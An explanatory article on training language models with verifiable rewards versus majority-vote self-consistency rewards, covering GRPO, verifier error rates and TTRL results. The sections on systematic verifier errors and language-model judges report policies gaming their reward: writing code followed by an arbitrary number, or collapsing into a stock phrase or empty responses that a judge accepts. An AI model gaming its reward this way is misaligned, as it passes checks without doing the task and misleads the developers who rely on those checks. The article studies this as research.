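# Verifiable rewards and self-consistency rewards: when a language model's own agreement can replace a correctness check

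## How reinforcement learning turns scored answers into a better model

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody shows the system the right action. Large language models write text one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time. Their developers use reinforcement learning mainly to improve performance in mathematics and programming, where a finished answer is often easy to check.

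The score usually comes from outside the model, from a source such as a reference answer, a set of unit tests or a proof checker. Collecting these costs money, and for hard enough questions nobody has them. Researchers have therefore tried to get the score from the model itself, most often by sampling many answers to a question and rewarding the most common one. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that such training frequently recovers most of the improvement that real checks deliver, even though the model is in effect grading itself, but that it can also raise accuracy for a time and then collapse. Both outcomes depend on how the training procedure uses the score.

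### Prompts, samples and final answers

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A sample is one complete response drawn at random from this probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Several samples for the same prompt form a group.

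A response to a mathematics problem contains reasoning followed by an answer. The training program scores only the answer, so it has to find it first. Developers usually instruct the model to put the answer in a fixed place, and Wilson and colleagues take whatever is in the last box of the response. The extraction method can affect scores considerably. During work on *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training a language model after its initial pre-training, the developers replaced a single extraction format with a rule that tries three. Reported scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, sometimes rose by up to 10 points. Measuring agreement depends on extraction as much as an external check does, because a program has to recognise that two samples gave the same answer before it can count them as agreeing.

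*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem in which a family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrées at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. The family spends $108, but one model response printed in the paper leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96. Suppose a weak model produces ten samples with the invented distribution below, and a verifier scores them. A verifier is any procedure outside the policy that decides whether a response is correct. This one gives a reward of 1 for the answer 108 and 0 for anything else.

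| Final answer | Samples | Slip in the reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | leaves out the appetizer | 0 | −0.65 |
| 108 | 3 | none | 1 | +1.53 |
| 90 | 2 | leaves out the tip | 0 | −0.65 |
| 120 | 1 | counts the appetizer twice | 0 | −0.65 |

### The training loop

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and that many later experiments use. At each step, the program draws a batch of prompts, samples a group of responses to each, scores every response, converts the scores into advantages and uses them to update the model's parameters. DeepSeek's best-known run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 32 questions per step with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in total. Wilson and colleagues use 256 prompts with 16 responses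 each, or 4,096.

The advantage of a sample is its reward relative to its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct sample gets an advantage of 0.7 / 0.46, or +1.53, and each wrong one gets −0.65. The advantages within a group always sum to zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the reward with a prediction from a second neural network, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. The scale of the reward also doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. *Tulu 3*, which used PPO, gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, but under the formula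 above, rewards of 10 and 1 give the same advantages.

To update the parameters, the program computes the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) for each sample, which is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log probability of that response. It multiplies each gradient by the sample's advantage, sums the results over all samples and prompts, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the sum. When only the final answer is scored, every token of a response receives the same advantage. A response that reaches 108 through two errors that cancel is therefore reinforced from beginning to end, and a careful derivation with a slip in its last line loses probability throughout. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, the update also changes its behaviour on prompts outside the batch.

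Sampling takes time, so developers often make several updates from one round of responses. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the training program generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches. By the later batches, the policy differs from the version that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of the current policy's probability to the earlier version's, and clips the ratio to limit how much any one response can change the policy.

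When all rewards in a group are equal, the prompt adds nothing to the sum, because each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero for every sample. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens on problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, when the policy's outputs lose their diversity during training. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues scored samples against reference answers and found that 92 of 256 prompts supplied no signal because all their samples received the same reward. When every sample is wrong, this kind of verifier can't supply the right answer, since it can only confirm one that the policy has already produced.

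Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A single correct sample among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87, against 1 for a correct sample in a group that is half right. Without the division, the two values would be 0.94 and 0.5. Not everyone considers this effect desirable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward checks, lists a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the standard deviation and another called DAPO that filters out groups with equal rewards.

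Many recipes also subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. This discourages the policy from drifting far from the text it used to write. *DeepSeekMath* gives the penalty a weight of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001 and also replaces the reference model every 400 steps. Wilson and colleagues train without the penalty.

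### Measuring the result

To test whether training has helped, researchers sample from the policy before and after training on problems with known answers. They measure success in several ways, which give very different results for the ten restaurant samples. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample is correct, here 30%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@10 is 100%, and pass@5 is about 92%, because only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five samples contain no correct answer. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples. Maj@10 is 0%, because the wrong answer, 96, appears four times and the correct answer, 108, appears three times. Benchmark scores average these measures over many problems.

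The measures are also useful in different situations. Pass@1 describes what a user gets from asking once. Anyone can benefit from a high maj@k by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer, without knowing the right one, but a high pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the correct response among the k.

Suppose training changes one of the four responses ending in 96 into one ending in 108. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 40%, maj@10 rises from 0% to 100%, and pass@10 doesn't change. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first experiments with GRPO, reporting in *DeepSeekMath* that training raised maj@k but not pass@k. Researchers still disagree about what a flat pass@k implies about a model's abilities.

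### From voting to training

Majority voting was first used to choose an answer, without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% (taking the most probable token at each step) to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, so a model needs some initial competence for voting to help much. The method also needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

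Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the response, adjusted for length. Accuracy barely changed (74.1%). The model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely, and the useful information came from how often the samples agreed.

In the same year, Huang and colleagues went further and used majority voting for training. For each question in a training set, they drew 32 samples from PaLM-540B, kept all those that ended in the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, without using the reference answer to check whether the majority was right. With voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. A single sample from the fine-tuned model was nearly as accurate as a vote among the original model's samples, and on some tasks more accurate. To explain why the wrong majorities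 did so little damage, they point to the GSM8K training questions, where answers shared by more of the samples were more often right. Wrong majorities therefore tend to be smaller and add fewer examples to the training data.

Huang and colleagues' method was still not reinforcement learning. They generated their data in advance from the original model and discarded the losing samples, whereas GRPO draws new samples as the policy changes and gives losing samples a negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* reports a comparison relevant to both differences, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and problems with known answers. Fine-tuning on correct samples from the current policy beat fine-tuning on correct samples from the initial policy, and GRPO beat both. GRPO's result is harder to interpret because GRPO also used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the fine-tuning methods treated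 all correct samples alike.

*Tulu 3* gave the external check its present name, "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", at the end of 2024. Until then, the reward for language models usually came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that tests correctness. The training used about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. The gains on GSM8K were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

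DeepSeek reported much larger gains a few weeks later. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model with no fine-tuning on worked examples. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based parts, one for a correct final answer and one for following the required format. During training, its pass@1 on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting over samples raised the trained model's score further, to 86.7%. So even after about ten thousand steps of training against reference answers, a vote over the model's samples was more accurate than a single sample, which leaves room for a reward based on agreement to improve the model.

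In 2025, several groups tried replacing the correctness check with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. They did so because reference answers are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach or pass the level of human experts, as He, Zuo and colleagues explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). Some methods, such as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), reward the answer with the most votes, while others reward the model's confidence in its own tokens. Training still samples a group of answers, scores them, compares the scores within the group and updates the model.

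In the restaurant problem, if majority vote replaces the verifier, the four responses ending in 96 earn the reward and become more likely, while the three correct responses become less likely, along with the rest. If the correct answer, 108, had been the most frequent, the two rewards would have agreed on every sample and contributed the same update. For a single prompt, then, the substitution does harm when the majority is wrong. But a training step adds up the updates from hundreds of prompts, some with right majorities and some with wrong ones, and applies the sum to parameters that all the prompts share. Wilson and colleagues compare the two rewards in this setting using two runs that start from the same model and see the same prompts at every step, one scored against reference answers and the other by majority vote. When does replacing the verifier with agreement leave the result unchanged?

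## What an external verifier can teach, and how it errs

Whether agreement can replace a verifier depends on what the verifier contributes. A verifier tests only one property of a response, and sometimes it gets even that property wrong. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that doesn't. Many of the error rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of these errors.

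### Answers, programs and proofs

An answer-matching verifier first converts the extracted answer and the reference answer to a common form, for example by turning fractions into decimals. It then compares the two strings, tests whether two numbers agree within a tolerance, or uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a reasoning model using string matching and symbolic comparison to check answers to 259,000 mathematics problems.

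Such verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers that they accept, is only 0.86 to 0.93, and falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and differences in language, formatting or notation explained most of the mistakes. Recall also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

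*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the choice between a rule-based checker and a language model checker made little difference in training when the answers were numbers or other simple objects, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers produce more false negatives as the model being trained gets stronger.

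Even when the checker matches an answer correctly, it does not check the reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the language model Claude judged 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that read whole solutions during training agreed with the answer checker on 85% to 90% of responses, and the disagreements included many responses that the checker accepted and the teacher did not. Both figures are rough estimates because they depend on a language model's judgement, and in *Cliff* agreement was lower with a weaker teacher. A correct answer with flawed reasoning counts as a false positive only if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers.

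For programming tasks, the verifier runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can't check other inputs, so wrong programs can pass when the tests are incomplete. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests of another set, MBPP, accept 15.3% of the base-model samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of these programs proved wrong on inspection. Tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of program repair in which 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

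*INTELLECT-2* gave a program a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. The paper avoided partial credit, which might have been more informative, because it could encourage the policy to memorise the public test cases.

A formal proof checker takes a theorem and a proof, written in a formal language such as Lean, and checks that each step follows by the rules of the logic. This verifies the reasoning, but not whether the formal theorem expresses the problem that someone meant to pose. A policy can therefore earn the reward by proving a statement that is trivially true because of a mistake in its formulation. An audit of five formal benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, ranging from such empty statements to ones that nobody could prove, though the auditors had mechanical proofs for only 398 of the findings. Most everyday problems are also written in ordinary language, and translating them into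 a formal language adds errors. One system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them reaches a precision of 84.5%.

Where rules don't work well, developers often use another language model to compare the response with the reference answer. These judges can interpret unusual notation, but they accept wrong responses more readily. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker in the same comparison accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model with the opposite tendency, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

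### Rewarding a rare correct answer

Despite these faults, a verifier can reward a correct answer that the policy rarely gives, whereas a majority vote can't. Suppose that one of sixteen samples is correct, nine share the same wrong answer, and the other six are scattered. With a verifier, the correct sample gets an advantage of +3.87 and every other sample gets −0.26, so the correct answer becomes more likely. With a majority vote, the nine identical wrong samples get +0.88 each and the correct one gets −1.13, so the correct answer becomes even rarer.

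The policy still has to find the answer by itself. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of sixteen contains at least one correct sample about 15% of the time. The other 85% of groups give no signal, because all their rewards are equal. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in sixty provides any signal.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model this by treating each prompt as a choice among a few ways of solving it. If p is the probability of a wrong response and the verifier makes no errors, GRPO reduces p at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Progress is fastest when the policy is right half the time. When it is right 1% of the time, progress is about 127 times slower, and when it is never right, p stays at 1. A real policy is less likely to get stuck because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on easier problems can therefore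 produce a first correct answer on a harder one, which the verifier can then reward.

Although the verifier rewards all correct responses equally, in the model the most common correct approach also gradually displaces the others, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

### Random errors

The simplest way to model a faulty verifier is to assume that its errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong response earns the reward, and let b be the false-negative rate, the probability that a correct response doesn't. On average, a wrong response then earns a and a correct one earns 1 − b. The gap between them is

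J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. If a share s of the group is correct, the average reward in the group is a + Js. Subtracting that average from the expected reward of each kind of response gives

correct response: (1 − b) − (a + Js) = J(1 − s)

wrong response: a − (a + Js) = −Js

A perfect verifier would give 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the expected signal by J, which leaves its direction unchanged as long as J is positive.

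In the restaurant problem, three of ten samples are correct, so a perfect verifier gives +0.7 to each correct sample and −0.3 to each wrong one, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The language-model judge, with the error rates measured on MATH-500 (a = 0.336 and b = 0.162), has J = 0.502. On average, a correct sample receives 0.838 and a wrong one 0.336, and the group average is 0.487. The signal is therefore +0.35 for correct samples and −0.15 for wrong ones, about half of what the perfect verifier gives. Dividing by the standard deviation of the observed rewards changes this fraction slightly, to 0.46. The rule-based checker has J = 0.896, so it loses only about a tenth of the signal.

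At J = 0, correct and wrong responses earn the same reward on average, as when a verifier accepts 30% of both. Individual updates still change the policy, because the verifier accepts some responses by chance, but these changes have no consistent direction. When J is below zero, wrong responses earn more on average than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues put this into an equation for the probability of a wrong response:

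dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Whether errors die out or take over depends on the sign of J, and the size of J affects only how fast this happens. They estimate that at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to follow the same path. They tested the prediction by corrupting rewards in a Python programming task with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

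Random errors slow learning, and a real training run stops before it has caught up, so they usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Gupta and Joshi note that in those programming runs, the score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The formula treats a and b alike, but these results suggest that false positives do more harm. A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy permanent because it holds the policy at a point that depends on J.

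Developers who know the error rates can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker as the main reward, uses a small language model to estimate how many correct answers the checker rejects, and adjusts the training update to compensate. With real checkers, this correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

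Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested a harsher kind of noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, so that every correct response to those questions got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, training failed. These results fit the formula surprisingly well, since J averages 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

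The formula fails for Llama-3.1-8B in the same experiments. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0% when the reward was reversed on only 30% of questions, where J = 0.4 predicts slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, and they claim robustness only for models that already reason well. The Qwen result may also be inflated, because Qwen models may have seen MATH-500 problems before the experiment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoids this problem by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, with a reward based on how close the answer is. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones, and collapsed quickly with inverted ones.

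How errors are distributed within a group also seems to matter, but the evidence conflicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they believed flipping those for individual responses would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on programming tasks that found the opposite. In that study, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

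### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn to exploit verifier errors that occur at random. But if the verifier errs on responses with a particular feature, the policy can produce that feature more often, which changes the error rate during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call these errors systematic. To study them, they trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers they always knew, and added one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy. After 500 steps, their pass@1 on new problems was as follows.

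| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
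| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, so J was close to zero, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

False positives were worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50, so all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. The two keywords led to different results because each was part of a broader pattern of behavior. The models mostly continued to do correct arithmetic after the polite word, but with the programming word they learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number, presented as the program's output.

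Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. A negative value means that these responses are worse on average than their group. They ran the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Frequent phrases caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to die out before the policy could exploit them. For example, two phrases had similar conditional advantages of −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the original model's responses and the second in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with the first as the trigger and at 89% with the second.

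The initial error rate would have given little warning. About 80% of responses were wrong at the start, so a phrase found in 12.8% of responses could have produced false positives on at most about 16% of the wrong ones. J was therefore at least 0.84, better than for many real checkers. The formula correctly gives the direction of the first update, but it can't predict where training ends once a and b depend on what the policy has learned.

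The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters. Still, the researchers planted these faults themselves, in a single arithmetic task, and natural faults vary more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with ordinary, incomplete unit tests. In three model families, the share of false positives didn't grow, and accuracy on held-out problems didn't suffer, even though nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The policies apparently learned no general way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

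Language-model judges are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that judges can be more accurate than rules on a fixed set of responses and still be worse to train against, because the policy produces responses outside that set. The survey's evidence here is limited because 44 of the 46 studies in it that train a policy use a Qwen model.

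Wrong reference answers also cause systematic error. They can be especially harmful when they match mistakes the policy already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports 8% to 10% lower accuracy with such labels, although *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that Qwen models tolerate them far better than Llama models.

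### A vote as a faulty verifier

Majority voting produces this kind of label whenever the majority is wrong, so the same analysis applies. When the majority is right, the vote rewards every correct sample and no others, so J = 1. When the majority is wrong, the vote rewards no correct sample, so b = 1 and J = −a. In the restaurant problem, it rewards four of the seven wrong samples, so J = −0.57. A rule-based checker with a sound reference loses part of the signal on many prompts but seldom reverses it. A vote is faultless on some prompts and harmful on others. The harmful cases resemble the reversed questions in the experiment by Lv and colleagues, except that they are not random and occur on problems where the policy tends to repeat the same mistake.

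A verifier and a vote are therefore both imperfect signals, but their errors differ. A rule-based checker errs mostly by withholding reward from correct answers, and its reference stays fixed while the policy changes. A vote rewards popular mistakes, and the policy can increase its reward just by agreeing with itself more often.

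## How agreement among samples becomes a reward

The best-known way to train on agreement is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). "Test time" means that the model has the questions it must answer but not the correct answers. TTRL keeps the training loop of GRPO and changes only the source of the reference answer.

### The TTRL algorithm

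For each question, the training program takes five steps:

1. It draws 64 responses from the current policy.
2. It extracts the final answer from each response.
3. It counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
4. It gives a reward of 1 to responses whose answer matches the label and 0 to the rest.
5. It keeps 32 of the 64 responses, converts their rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

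A vote over 64 responses gives a steadier label than a vote over 32, and training on only 32 of the 64 saves computation. Each time a question recurs, the program takes a new vote over the updated policy's responses, so the label can change during training. Questions recur often because the benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Zuo and colleagues train on them for 80 episodes.

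The "majority" answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of the votes. In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, the answer that appears first in the group wins a tie, so if all sixteen samples give different answers, the first one gets the reward. A response without a readable answer has no vote and gets a reward of 0.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) applies TTRL to mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not to programming benchmarks, because voting requires matching answers. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so counting identical outputs would find little agreement.

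### Which answer the vote converges on

Drawing more samples makes the vote more reliable in one respect only. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong label, using a question with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote over n samples picks something other than the most probable answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

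U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If each sample is correct with probability ρ, V is at most exp(−2n(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. B doesn't depend on n. With enough samples, the vote almost always returns the policy's most probable answer, and the label is then correct only if that answer is correct.

Suppose each sample is correct with probability ρ = 0.6. A single sample is wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote over 15 samples about 21% of the time, and a majority vote over 65 samples about 5% of the time. If ρ is 0.4, these error rates become 60%, about 79% and about 95%, so a larger vote is more likely to choose the wrong label.

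When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with far fewer than half of the votes. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives an error bound for this case that also falls exponentially with the number of samples, provided the correct answer is more probable than each alternative. For example, a correct answer with a probability of 20% wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but one with 45% loses if a single wrong answer has 46%.

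The idea that a vote can find the truth goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters decide independently and that each is more likely than not to be right on the question at hand. A model's high average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the second assumption holds for each question. For example, a model's samples might be right 70% of the time overall. If every sample had a 70% chance of being right on every question, a vote over 65 samples would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the model always got the same 70% of questions right and always gave the same wrong answers to the others, the vote would be right on only 70% of the questions, however many samples it used. Jurors may have different misconceptions, but samples from one model share the same ones because, although drawn independently, they come from the same probability distribution.

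Real models fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, with votes over 16, 32 and 64 samples. Larger votes gave steadier labels and steadier improvement. But taking more samples can't reveal B, because when all the samples give the same answer, the vote is unanimous whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Accurate rewards from a wrong label

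A wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose a group of 16 samples contains one wrong answer three times, the correct answer once, and twelve other wrong answers once each. A verifier would reward one sample, for a group average of 1/16, whereas the vote rewards three, for an average of 3/16. Subtracting these averages from the rewards gives the advantages below, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

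| Final answer | Samples | Verifier's reward | Verifier's advantage | Vote's reward | Vote's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wrong answer | 3 | 0 | −0.0625 | 1 | +0.8125 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +0.9375 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| Other wrong answers | 12 | 0 | −0.0625 | 0 | −0.1875 |

The label is wrong, yet 12 of the 16 rewards are right, because the twelve scattered answers deserve 0 and get it. Label accuracy, the share of prompts with a correct majority answer, is 0% for this one prompt. Reward accuracy, the share of samples that get the reward a correct verifier would give, is 75%. In general, if a wrong majority answer has a share m of the samples and the correct answer has a share p, then

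reward accuracy = 1 − m − p

When the majority answer is correct, reward accuracy is 100%. If the majority answer is wrong, the reward is wrong only for the samples that gave that answer, which are rewarded when they shouldn't be, and for any correct samples, which go unrewarded.

Zuo and colleagues use this effect to explain why TTRL works on AIME 2024, where the vote is often wrong. At the start of training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy was 37% and reward accuracy was 92%. They call the correct zeros a "Lucky Hit". They also argue that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and they are more scattered. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which applies voting to in-context reinforcement learning, gives the same explanation for a similar gap on AIME 2024, where its label accuracy was 16.56% and its reward accuracy was 71.71%.

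But high reward accuracy doesn't show that the policy can learn from the reward. A reward of 0 for every response agrees with the verifier on every wrong response, so its accuracy is 1 − p, which is higher than the vote's accuracy whenever the majority is wrong. In the example, it gets 15 of 16 rewards right, but the policy learns nothing because all the rewards are equal. Similarly, if the 16 samples in each group all gave different wrong answers, Wilson and colleagues' rule for ties would reward one arbitrary sample per group. Reward accuracy would be 94%, but the policy would only become more likely to make arbitrary mistakes.

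By the same test, the 92% figure for AIME 2024 mostly reflects how often the model was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an accuracy of 12.9%, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time.

The other five points are informative, because the vote is more accurate than the constant reward only if more samples belong to correct majorities than to wrong ones. Zuo and colleagues also report that the most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of the base model's predictions. Together, the three figures imply that about 11% of all samples belonged to a correct majority and about 6% to a wrong one, though this is a rough estimate because the measurements used different sampling settings. The estimate suggests that the useful part of the signal came from the 37% of problems with a correct label, where the vote and the verifier give identical rewards.

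On the other problems, the lucky zeros don't favor the correct answer over the wrong ones. In the example, the vote lowers the probability of the twelve scattered answers, as a verifier would, but lowers that of the correct answer by the same amount. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loss of information, since voting reduces dozens of responses to a single answer and treats all the others alike. In the example, Youden's index J is −0.2 for the vote and 0 for the constant reward.

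*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a better measure of the damage from a wrong label: the difference between the advantages that the true label and the voted label would produce. In the example, the difference is 1.125 for the correct sample, 0.875 for each sample with the repeated wrong answer, and 0.125 for each of the others. The others get the right reward but the wrong advantage because the wrong label changes the group average. *TRUER* (2026) trains a separate model to correct rewards, with emphasis on the two cases with large errors, incorrect majorities and correct minorities.

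### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table gives pass@1 before and after training, in percent. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
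| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but each AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 points, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 27-point gain amounts to about eight problems. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through extensive reasoning training, also improved on AIME 2024, from 51.7% to 69.2%. Models that could solve almost none of the problems beforehand gained little or nothing. Ministral-8B-Instruct rose from 1.3% to 3.3%, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero.

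On GPQA-Diamond, most models gained only a few points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. One likely reason is that each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and most of these models started only slightly above that. With only three wrong options, wrong answers also can't scatter widely. At least a quarter of the samples must share the most frequent answer, and when that answer is wrong, all of those samples are still rewarded.

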